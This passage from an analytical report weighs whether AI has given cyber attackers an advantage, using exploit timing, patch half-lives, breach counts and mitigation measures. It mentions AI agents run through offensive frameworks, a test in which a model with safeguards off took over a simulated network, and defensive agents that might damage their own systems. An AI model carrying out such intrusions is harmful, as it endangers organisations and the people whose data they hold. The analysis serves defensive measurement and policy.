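The same data offer a cheap improvement. Only 8 of the 63 flaws had a rule before publication, and people connected with the company that wrote the rules had found five of those. Many other rules came out within ten days after publication. Pauley and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the rule writers had received advance notice and released every rule from the first 30 days on the day of publication. The share of flaws defended before the first attack would have risen from 54 to 65 percent. (Their paper gives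 the starting share as 56, 54 and 52 percent in different places, which amounts to one or two flaws.)

They also compared the telescope's records with CISA's known-exploited list. Of the 63 flaws, 44 were on the list, and the telescope had recorded attacks on 26 of these before CISA listed them. For half of the flaws, the lead was more than 30 days. This is partly because CISA started its list in November 2021, eight months after the telescope began recording. Some of the early traffic was also aimed at other software and matched the flaw by accident.

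### Later checks

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study on newer traffic, but several people have rechecked the comparison with CISA's list and found shorter leads.

Netzer (2026), in *Exploited Before CISA KEV*, covers all 122 flaws that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026. Eight had confirmed attacks before the listing, by a median of 5.5 days and at most 31. Netzer works in marketing for Nucleus, which sells early warnings of this kind, and so had a commercial incentive to find more than eight. However, Netzer counted only publicly confirmed attacks, a stricter test than the telescope's, which records attempts without anyone having to confirm them. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects threat reports from social media and caught eight flaws between 0.4 and 13.4 days before CISA listed them in the spring of 2026. The list of eight includes only flaws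 that the system caught early, so it shows that a lead is possible but not how common one is.

Garrity reports that in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list. By the time of that report, CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. CISA's list is meant for software that matters to US agencies, so many of the other 49 may never appear on it. A study that uses CISA's list to date attacks therefore misses many attacked flaws.

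### Indicators worth following

The table lists eight indicators that an organisation, an industry body or a government could update twice a year. For each one, it gives the interval or unit and the direction of change that would favour attackers.

| Indicator | Source | Interval or unit | Change that favours attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit, as the shares of flaws attacked within 1, 7 and 30 days among those attacked within 90 | Known-exploited lists, with decoy records for the dates | Public disclosure to first attack, every flaw followed for 90 days | Early shares rise |
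| Number and share of all disclosed flaws attacked within 90 days | Known-exploited lists and the full set of CVE records | 90 days from disclosure | Both rise |
| Share of systems unpatched at days 7, 30 and 90 | The organisation's own scanner, or a large survey | Patch release to installation | Shares rise, above all at day 90 |
| Exposure per system | First-attack dates combined with the patch curve | First attack to installation, up to one year | Days rise |
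| Adaptation time for detection rules | Decoy records and logs of rule updates | First use of a variant to a working rule on half of the systems | Time lengthens |
| Cost of a variant that forces a new rule | A laboratory test repeated with the newest AI models | Dollars and minutes per escape | Cost falls |
| False-positive rate | Current rules run over a fixed collection of harmless traffic | Share wrongly flagged, at the same detection rate | Rate rises |
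| Share of criminal intrusions contained before they spread | Incident records | First usable alert to containment | Share falls |

The fixed follow-up in the first two rows avoids right truncation. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses fixed follow-up windows of 30, 60 and 90 days.

Mosk's results also show why the second row needs both a number and a share. The study covers 13 large US organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Compared with other large firms outside China, the share of their flaws attacked within three months fell by about two thirds, from 1.9 percent, but the number stayed at about 6.5 a month. The firms were publishing many more flaws, and attackers didn't use the added ones, which Mosk calls dilution. Someone who saw only the share might think attackers were losing ground, although they were using as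 many flaws as before. If the number of attacked flaws stayed the same, disclosures would have to triple to cut the share by two thirds. Mosk puts their growth at two thirds or more, so the size of the fall is uncertain, and Mosk treats it as suggestive.

A fixed window doesn't remove every bias. Among the attacked flaws in Mosk's data, the first evidence of an attack arrived within 90 days for 76 percent of those at the 13 organisations but only 38 percent of those in Chinese products, which are mostly routers and cameras. The median delays were 0 and 175 days, respectively. Mosk attributes the difference to later detection of attacks on Chinese products. A 90-day share can therefore fall when more of the year's flaws are in devices that few people monitor. Reporting the share separately for each kind of product avoids this, as does publishing a one-year share once the flaws are old enough.

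The cost of a variant should be the average amount spent to produce one that evades detection, including the failed attempts. This cost can fall because models get cheaper or because detection rules get worse, so it should be reported with the catch rate. Each test also has to use the best model available at the time, because keeping the same model for comparability would measure only changes in the rules.

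### Keeping the series honest

Definitions have to stay fixed in how they are applied to the data, as well as in wording. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, on 28 October 2026, took 40 percent of its attack dates from a database of published exploits, which one of their data collectors had mislabelled as attacks. Correcting the label cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86, and cut the median delay from attack to patch, among flaws patched after the attack, from 39.5 days to 10.6. Another list had filled in missing listing dates with the time the CVE record appeared. Treating those as real dates more than doubled the number of flaws that appeared to have been attacked before disclosure, most of them by a fraction of a second. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found both errors because their software stores the source of every date. Without that record, the errors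 could have stayed in the series for years.

When a definition must change, the old and new versions should run side by side on the same flaws. For example, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System gives a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, and its maintainers changed the underlying model in June 2026. Mosk compared the scores of the same flaws just before and just after the change, and the mean barely moved, so a rise after June would reflect the flaws and not the new model.

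Evidence about old flaws keeps arriving, so a fair comparison uses periods of the same age. For example, flaws from early 2026 as recorded in January 2027 can be compared with flaws from early 2025 as recorded in January 2026. This requires a saved copy of the data from each date, because the public lists are overwritten as they grow.

Thresholds should be set before the data are collected. An article on Lawfare, from the same line of work as the framework below, recommends establishing a baseline, proposing how the curves should move if a policy works, and then tracking them. A change is worth acting on only if it is larger than chance would probably produce. VulnCheck's count of flaws attacked within a month of publication is near 200. If such counts vary by chance alone, the difference between two periods has a standard error of about 20, so a rise to 215 could easily be chance, but a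 rise to 245 probably reflects a real change. Counts as small as Mosk's 6.5 a month would need to rise by almost half over six months to be distinguishable from noise. A sensible rule is to call a change real only if it passes the threshold in two consecutive periods.

Targets cause a different problem, because people change their behaviour to meet them. In June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive that requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone others (CISA, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, and some low-risk ones can wait until a system's next major upgrade. SecurityWeek reports that under the older rules, agencies had to give the status of listed flaws but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

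The new directive will probably make the average patching time worse while making agencies safer. Suppose an agency used to patch 100 flaws with a half-life of 30 days each, and attackers use five of them from the day of the patch. The agency now patches those five with a half-life of three days and the other 95 with a half-life of 120. The half-life of a typical flaw has quadrupled, but exposure to each of the five has dropped from 43 days per system to 4. However, if attackers start using one of the 95 postponed flaws on day 60 and the agency keeps to its slow schedule, that flaw adds about 122 days of exposure per system, compared with 11 under the old pace. Two such misjudgements would cancel the gain on the other five. An agency that speeds up as soon as a flaw comes under attack would lose much less, so the time from that moment to installation deserves its own deadline.

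For the most dangerous flaws, the directive also requires a check for signs of intrusion. Patching ends a system's exposure but does not remove an intruder who got in before the patch, and exposure as defined here leaves out that intruder's continued access.

Deadlines can also produce better figures without better protection. If the clock starts at detection, a team can meet its deadline by scanning less often. A team can also close a ticket by accepting the risk, or take an awkward server out of the scanner's reach. The remedy is to publish each target with a figure that gets worse when people game it:

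- the patch deadline, with a scan from outside that the team doesn't control
- the speed of new detection rules, with the false-positive rate and the share of old samples the rules still catch
- the time to contain an intruder, with the share of intrusions that produced no usable alert

### Healey's indicators of who is winning

Jason Healey of Columbia University has worked on the same question for whole countries. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) define winning as a lasting shift of system-wide advantages away from attackers. They sort indicators under threat, vulnerability and consequence, and for each they list what defenders should expect to see if the advantage is shifting toward them, using figures that security companies already publish. Schneier, in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, quotes Healey's view that trends matter and specifics don't.

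Healey and Jain's reading of time to exploit is the opposite of the one in the table. They count the fall in Mandiant's average from 63 days to five as a good sign, because if owners patch faster, old flaws stop working and attackers have to hurry to use new ones. They also expect more zero-days, at higher prices, when defence improves. Their argument is reasonable, so we can't tell from time to exploit alone which side is gaining.

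Exposure can separate the two explanations because it includes the patching speed that Healey and Jain's reading depends on. They cite Cobalt, a company that tests customers' defences by attacking them. Its clients cut the median time to fix serious findings from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in the latest year. Taking those medians as half-lives, and assuming attacks starting on day 63 and then on day 5, exposure falls from 109 days per system to 49. On these figures, defenders gained even though attackers sped up. With a constant half-life of 43 days, the same change in attack timing would have raised exposure from 22 days to 57. Owners would have had to cut the half-life to 19 days to keep exposure at 22.

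The data on both defenders and attackers are weak. Cobalt's clients pay for tests and are probably more careful than most, and much of the fall in Mandiant's average comes from changes in the sample. Verizon's figures, published after Healey and Jain wrote, also suggest the opposite trend. If the median patching time rose from 32 to 43 days and attacks still began on day 5, exposure rose from 41 days to 57.

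Healey and Jain prefer trends to exact values, but trends are reliable only while the error stays the same from year to year. A list that always dates attacks ten days late still gives the right trend, but adding new sources to the list distorts it, as does a rise in disclosures that changes the mix of flaws. Both happened between 2024 and 2026. Healey and Jain also argue that policymakers can be more confident when sources with different data agree. That is sound when the data are separate, but several of the best-known patching surveys select their flaws from CISA's list, so a change in what CISA lists would shift their results together.

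Healey and Jain found more improvement in threat and vulnerability than they expected. Attackers were turning to harder methods, victims were finding more intruders themselves, and dwell times had dropped from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. They say this drop remains after accounting for ransomware. The share of applications without any of the most common serious web flaws rose from 32 percent in 2020 to 52 percent in 2025, according to the testing company Veracode.

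The consequences got worse over the same years. Healey and Jain cite Cyentia's finding that firms report 6.5 times as many incidents per quarter as in 2008, and that the median loss per incident is 15 times higher. Fuller reporting may explain part of the rise in incidents, but it would tend to add small cases and so lower the median loss. But ransom payments fell by 35 percent in 2024, although the number of victims was at or near a record.

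None of the eight indicators in the table measures harm, so they could all improve while losses grew, as happened with Healey and Jain's indicators. Losses might grow because more systems depend on each other or because attackers choose richer victims. *Counting the Costs* (2025), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that the main gap in US cybersecurity policy is the lack of reliable figures on outcomes, and proposes that a single office collect them. A yearly count of victims and losses next to the exposure series would show whether fewer exposed days lead to less damage.

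Healey and Jain eventually want to replace indicators with goals, such as cutting the worldwide mean time to detect an intruder from days to under 24 hours. That goal needs the same safeguards as a patch deadline, and the mean, like any measure of dwell time, should exclude intrusions that attackers announced.

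## Judging the claim that attackers have gained the advantage

People who say that AI has given attackers the advantage often mean four things: attacks start sooner, AI is the reason, attackers break into more systems as a result, and the change will last. Each needs its own evidence, because any one can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
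| Attacks start sooner | Attackers reach a larger share of new flaws within days, with every flaw followed for the same time | Taking a change in the sample for a change in speed |
| AI is the reason | The change starts when attackers get capable models, and is largest where those models help most | Crediting AI with a trend that began before it |
| Attackers break into more systems as a result | Counts of separate break-ins, with the date and the way in for each | Counting reports |
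| The change will last | Measurements of how many flaws remain to find and how fast fixes get installed | Assuming that next year will be like this one |

Attacks could start sooner while break-ins become rarer. Healey and Jain would expect this if owners patched faster and old flaws stopped working. AI could also cause more break-ins without making any attack start sooner. In the PaperCut campaign, other intruders had used the same flaws days before the AI agents did, and the agents mainly let one person attack hundreds of servers.

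Evidence that attacks start sooner is mixed. Mandiant's average time to exploit kept falling through 2025, but VulnCheck's count of new flaws attacked within a month stayed near 200 in the first half of 2026. Neither series covers autumn 2026, when reports of AI-driven attacks multiplied.

### Is AI the reason?

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025. It had already fallen by 64 days by 2024, when the mean was −1 day and few attackers were using AI agents, so AI agents can't be the main cause of the decline. Chatbots had been available since late 2022, but Timothée Chauvin, who had assessed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with the research group Epoch AI, describes exploit-writing by AI in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* as still nascent at the start of 2026, with a big jump when that model arrived in the spring. AI agents might account for some of the last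 six days of the decline, but revisions to a few dates could also explain them.

AI may still have changed things since the spring of 2026, and four kinds of evidence would help to show it.

A break in the trend is the most obvious sign, but the analyst has to choose its date in advance. An analyst who tries twelve possible months, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, could find a "break" up to 46 percent of the time when nothing has changed. April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, is a poor choice because Anthropic held that model back, and the attackers whose files researchers have recovered used DeepSeek models. The right date is when capable models became cheap for criminals, but nobody has established when that was.

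The monthly counts are also small. In half a year, about 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, or about 33 a month, and chance alone moves a count that size by about six either way. A single month would have to reach about 45 to stand out. The data also lag. On 6 December 2026, only flaws published by 7 September have a full 90 days of follow-up, so a 90-day measure can't yet cover the autumn.

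Defenders got the new models too, which makes any break in the trend harder to interpret. If their AI tools find more flaws, vendors publish more patches, and attackers can study each patch to learn how to exploit the flaw it fixes. The number of attacked flaws could then rise even if no attacker used AI. AI would still be the cause, but the remedy would be different from the one needed if attackers were using it.

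Another sign would be a rise in the share of flaws that attackers use. Chauvin notes that CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, while about 4,000 flaws published that year were rated critical, a 17-fold gap. Chauvin attributes most of the gap to attackers' lack of time and expects it to close as exploits become easier to write. But the two numbers describe different sets of flaws. CISA's list includes old flaws and some rated below critical, and it omits software that doesn't matter to US agencies. Some critical flaws are in products that hardly anyone runs, and attackers would ignore those however easy they became to exploit.

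A sounder measure would follow each critical flaw from one quarter for 90 days and count how many attackers used. If that share rose from a few percent to a third, the most likely explanation would be that exploits had become easier to produce. As an early indication, VulnCheck's broader list gained 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, 12 percent more than half of the 2025 total, while the number of published flaws grew much faster. The gap between published and exploited flaws was therefore widening up to June, perhaps partly because of the dilution that Mosk describes.

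Comparing kinds of flaw avoids some of these problems, since most other changes in 2026 affected all kinds alike. According to Chauvin, most severe flaws are easy to spot for anyone who reads the right piece of code. They include injection flaws, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command. The exceptions are mostly weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, some memory errors, and race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of two operations. Suppose the share of injection flaws attacked within 30 days rises from 2 to 3.5 percent, while the share for race conditions rises from 1 to 1.2 percent. General conditions don't explain the 1.3-point difference between the two rises.

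This comparison works less well for N-days because Chauvin's list concerns how hard flaws are to find, and a patch shows attackers where to look. A race condition, for example, may be hard to discover but fairly easy to exploit once there is a fix. Sorting flaws by how often AI models succeed in exploiting each type would be better, and a benchmark as large as ExploitGym could measure this. A change in which software attackers prefer to target could also look like an effect of AI. Flaws in WordPress and similar software made up an unusually large part of VulnCheck's list in early 2026, and many such flaws are injection flaws.

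Recovered logs, such as those GreyNoise and Unit 42 examined, are the only direct evidence. They prove that AI took part in a campaign, but they don't establish what the attacker would have managed without it, and only careless attackers leave them behind. Decoy servers give a better idea of how much attack traffic comes from AI agents, since an operator can calculate the share of sessions that look like an agent's work. That share measures attempts, though, and an agent may achieve less in a thousand attempts than a person does in ten.

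### Are attackers breaking into more systems?

The best-informed statement from the autumn is a blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations deal with attacks. The post is about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs designed for security testing that let AI models run hacking tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen such attacks rise markedly since September, across several sectors. The agency named Artex as the most widely used framework, and Artex reportedly had a part in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

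The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave attackers no new abilities, and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected programming interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an agent in minutes.

A forgotten key has no CVE number, disclosure date or patch. A rise in attacks on such weaknesses would not change the time to exploit or the patch half-life, so the usual statistics could miss most of what the NCSC describes. The NCSC's finding supports the claim that AI is adding to attacks, but it does not show whether attacks on new flaws start sooner.

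The finding has limits as evidence of a rise, partly because Martin's article gives no figure for it. The NCSC also said that the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect. An agency will recognise noisy AI attacks and miss quiet ones, and it will recognise more of the noisy ones as its staff learn what each framework looks like. Some of the rise since September may be due to better recognition, though reports from victims in several sectors make it unlikely that this explains all of it.

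Japan has the most striking numbers. Companies there must report personal data leaks to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The counts below come from *Double Trouble* (2026), a summary of the commission's data, and from Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
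|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to September 2026 | 1,264 | 6.9 |
| September 2026 alone | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

At September's pace, the commission would have received about 160 reports in the first 16 days of October. It received five times as many, far more than chance would produce. PHP2Shell played no part in the increase, because the first recorded attempt to exploit those flaws came on 17 October, the day after the count ended.

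Quicker exploits can't explain a fivefold jump within weeks either. At a patching half-life of 43 days, bringing the first attack forward from day 63 to the day of the patch raises the average exposure per system from 22 days to 62. That increase is less than threefold, and Mandiant's average time to exploit took about six years to fall that far.

The number of reports is the number of successful attacks multiplied by the average number of organisations each one affects, the share of those organisations that notice, and the share of those that report it. If successful attacks, organisations affected per attack and the share reporting each rose by 70 percent, there would be about five times as many reports.

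Victims per attack may have risen a great deal. *Double Trouble* notes that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, and that such cases are becoming more common. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which attackers hit KARTE, a service run by Plaid, on 13 November and data leaked from about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, the attack would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

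The same article cites a survey by MM Research Institute that found 237 data breaches in Japan in November, 52 of them at service providers of this kind, which had fewer than ten a month until the summer. The survey evidently counts KARTE as one case, since the 2,200 companies involved far exceed its total of 237, so its figures can't be compared with the commission's. Its definition is better for judging attackers' activity, while the commission's is better for judging how many organisations had to deal with a leak. Neither is much use for judging harm to people. The often-quoted figure of 260 million people affected is about twice Japan's population because many people appear in several leaks.

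Several other things limit what the reports can show:

- They date the discovery, so a break-in from June that somebody noticed in October counts for October.
- Financial and telecommunications companies don't appear in these figures, so the true total is probably higher.
- News of large leaks prompts other companies to check their systems and to report what they find.
- The October figures are preliminary, and the commission had never released such statistics before.

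AI's part in the jump is an assumption. *Double Trouble* says only that people think many of the breaches involved AI tools. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* offers an explanation specific to Japan, which is that the Japanese language used to protect companies from foreign criminals and AI translation has removed that protection. If so, AI caused the jump mostly by improving deception, and we shouldn't expect a jump of the same size in countries that work in English. Data on how the intruders got in could test this, because language matters a great deal for a fraudulent email but hardly at all for an attack on a website. Several companies that reported leaks in late October described unauthorised access to their websites or other systems.

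A regulator could make its counts much more useful by publishing one line per attack, with the date of the break-in, how the attackers got in, and the number of organisations affected. Japan's commission already collects reports from companies, so it may have much of this information.

### Will the change last?

Chauvin makes the clearest argument that defenders will eventually gain from AI. Finding flaws used to take so much skilled labour that attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the world's code. Defenders rarely found the same flaws as attackers, so those flaws stayed useful to attackers. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, seemed likely to change that but took too much work to set up. AI can search almost any code with little labour, so defenders can search all of it, and in the limit attackers have no unknown flaws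 left to use.

Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model can find as many old flaws there. The estimate can be tested by checking whether each new model finds fewer flaws in the same code. Microsoft was still breaking its own monthly record for fixes in the autumn, but the total can also rise because companies are searching code nobody had searched before.

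More thorough searching helps defenders only under certain conditions. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can still use the flaws that it found and the defender missed.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws left to the attacker, independent searches | Flaws left to the attacker, identical searches |
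|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 250 | 0 |
| 75% | 188 | 0 |
| 98% | 20 | 0 |

If attackers and defenders search independently, going from finding few flaws to finding many leaves defenders worse off until both sides find nearly everything. The attacker has nine times as many flaws the defender missed when each side finds 75 percent of them, roughly Chauvin's estimate for Mythos Preview, as when each finds 2 percent. The defender is safe sooner if both sides find the same flaws, or if the defender searches first with a better model. Chauvin thinks two sides using the same AI model would find many of the same flaws, which favours defence, but also notes that attackers look for flaws in code they know nobody has fuzzed. With AI, they could likewise choose products whose makers have never run a capable model over them.

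Some software owners are already using AI to look for flaws in their own systems. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a British government trial in which departments used frontier models to find 407 problems, some of which would have let outsiders bypass logins or run code. One department turned an audit of hundreds of services into a procedure that others could repeat. The benefit depends on how many of the problems the departments have fixed, which the count does not measure.

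Chauvin expects a rough 2026 and 2027 for this reason. Every patch for an old flaw reveals that flaw to attackers, so anyone who hasn't installed the patch is more exposed than before. Many industrial and household devices never get updates. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record.

Chauvin is more pessimistic about what attackers do with flaws, and distinguishes writing exploits from breaking into networks. Writing an exploit for a known flaw mostly helps attackers, though it can also convince a busy maintainer that a bug matters. That advantage should shrink as the flaws run out. Breaking into a live network and moving around inside it doesn't require new flaws, and Chauvin thinks AI could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, for a long time.

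The reasoning is economic. Skilled intruders are scarce, so they pick the richest targets and leave the rest alone, however weak the defences. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 of an expert's time and yields $1,000, so nobody does it. If an agent can do the work for $168, attacks pay when more than about one in six succeeds. $168 was the median cost for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to take over a hardened simulated company network in a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 1 December. The test had no active defenders, the model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it extra access at the start, so a real, actively defended network would cost more to take over. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same day.

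Dan Lahav, who heads the AI security company Irregular, warns in *The End-State Fallacy* against assuming that the next few years will resemble the long run. Lahav agrees that a world in which AI checks every line of code and patches faster than attackers can strike is a real possibility. But Lahav argues that for now AI is adding to offensive ability faster than to defensive capacity, and that closing the gap would take a deliberate strategy to speed up defence. Chauvin doesn't commit the fallacy, because half of Chauvin's argument is that the transition will be rough. The warning applies to people who quote only the hopeful half, and it matters most to organisations with old equipment, for which the transition could last as long as the equipment does.

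The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, which has no connection with Lahav's company, argues that automation makes state hacking operations more efficient but not more effective, and that defence probably gains more from it than attack does. That argument concerns governments pursuing strategic aims, whereas efficiency alone may be enough for a criminal who wants a thousand small ransoms.

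*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025, Georgetown University) is the widest survey of the question. Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature for why attackers have the advantage and nine for why defenders do, then examined how AI might change each. The table lists eight of these arguments that bear on speed, with the measurement that would reveal each shift.

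| Asymmetry | Favours | How AI may change it | Measurement to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks take time | Defenders | Campaigns get shorter, unless one slow step remains | First entry to damage |
| Attackers must pass every layer of defence | Defenders | The side that speeds up more gains; defenders can also add delays on purpose | Share of intrusions contained before they spread |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Defenders | Small organisations can afford constant monitoring, but attackers may fool the AI | First usable alert to response |
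| More people defend than attack | Defenders | Defenders share discoveries faster | New variant to detection rule |
| Attackers need only one success | Attackers | Attackers make many more attempts | Break-ins per exposed day |
| Defence has to be reliable | Attackers | AI can test updates, so that owners install them sooner | Patch half-life |
| Defence has more bureaucracy | Attackers | Approvals stay slow while attacks speed up | Wait before patching starts |
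| Many systems depend on one component | Attackers | AI may add components and dependencies | Victims per successful attack |

Lohn concludes that the subject has too many sides for a single answer, and calls the individual judgments preliminary. The most important one for measurement is that writing patches has seldom been the main delay, because installing them takes much longer. Lohn therefore argues that AI that helps owners test updates would do more good than AI that writes them. The patching surveys support this.

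Lohn also offers a thought experiment that approaches Chauvin's argument from the opposite side. A strong defensive agent finds and closes a million possible ways in, while a weak attacking agent thinks of only a thousand. The attacker still wins if one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. If each idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being missing, the attacker has a way in 63 percent of the time. If the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one can, the attacker has no way in. As in the calculation above, the result depends on how much the two searches overlap, and nobody has published a measurement of that. A laboratory could measure it by having two different models search the same code and counting the flaws both find.

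Defenders face another disadvantage, though it may be temporary. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says they can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a defender's agent that shuts down the company's own server causes the damage it was meant to prevent. Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on.

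In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects new software to favour defenders and old software to favour attackers. He says nobody yet knows, among other things, how well AI will find flaws in software whose source code is secret, how soon it will write reliable patches that customers install promptly, or whether defensive AI systems can resist manipulation. Laboratory tests have begun to answer the first question. Mythos Preview reproduced 18 of 21 Windows flaws from compiled files, using the patches as a guide.

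An attackers' advantage can fade, but the one behind the internet worms of 1999 to 2004 lasted about five years. A Lawfare article by someone who led a bank's response to the worms cites an estimate that they caused over $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars, or some $50 billion a year. Good management made no difference at the bank, because the worms exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's software. Worms on that scale later became much rarer, although WannaCry and NotPetya followed in 2017. Part of the remedy was a firewall that Microsoft switched on by default in Windows in 2004, which blocked attacks on unpatched flaws.

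### Blocking and containing before the patch

*Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, wants organisations to measure the mean time to mitigate instead of the mean time to patch. His argument starts from the Zero Day Clock, which currently puts the average time to exploit at one day for 2026 and forecasts one minute for 2027. Little evidence supports the forecast. O'Brien also points out that attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began 19 minutes after disclosure. However, the first confirmed successes came days later.

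The case for mitigation does not depend on the Clock. Attackers used many flaws before any patch existed, some equipment will never get one, and the weaknesses in the NCSC's report cannot be fixed with a patch. Chichester, an NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, says "We all have systems we can't patch". The advice there is to expose fewer systems, deal with old ones and tighten control over who can log in. The NCSC's December advice, as summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), was to combine mitigation with patching, by reducing what can be reached from the internet and patching within hours.

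The first two measures below come from the NCSC and Schneier, the next five from O'Brien, and the last from *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025).

| Measure | Interval it shortens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take a service off the public internet | Patch release to installation: outsiders can't reach the system while it waits | The owner has to know that the service exists and be able to do without public access |
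| Filter hostile input before it reaches unpatched software | Same interval, and new variant to detection rule if the filter adapts | Attackers find ways around filters |
| Block programs by what they do | New variant to detection rule | False alarms |
| Run only approved programs | New variant to detection rule, to zero for any unapproved program | Attackers can misuse an approved one |
| Give each account and AI agent the least access it needs | None directly; it slows the intruder's spread, which leaves more time for containment | Takes constant upkeep |
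| Inspect data before it leaves a device | Break-in to discovery | Comes late in the attack |
| Tie each AI agent's action to a named person | First usable alert to containment, because an analyst knows whom to ask | Covers the company's own agents only |
| Let customers write their own patches | The wait for the vendor's fix | Unclear liability, and the patch may break the software |

Schneier and colleagues describe the idea of customers writing their own patches as speculation, and nobody has measured how such patches perform. Symantec sells security software, so O'Brien's list leans towards things a company can buy.

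Blocking attacks gives defenders more time to patch, and how much more depends on how soon attackers get around the block. If attackers exploit a flaw from the day its patch is released, and the patching half-life is 43 days, each system is exposed for 62 days on average. A filter that protects 80 percent of the unpatched systems from the second day onwards would cut that to 13 days, while halving the half-life would cut it to 31. If attackers get past the filter on day 30 and nobody repairs it, average exposure is 44 days. Halving the half-life as well would reduce that to 16 days. An organisation that stopped measuring its patching, as O'Brien suggests, wouldn't know how long its filters need to work.

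Containment time needs to be measured separately, because the delay often comes from people. The Dutch institute that AI agents attacked in September took 19 hours to respond after detecting the attack. Letting staff disconnect a machine at night without waiting for a meeting could have saved most of that time, and it costs far less than new software.

Mean time to mitigate has the same weakness as the closed-ticket averages for patching, and it also needs a strict end point. A team could stop the clock when it switches a filter on, even if the filter doesn't work. Stopping the clock only when a test attack fails against the protected system is harder to fake, and repeating the test every week would show when the protection lapses.
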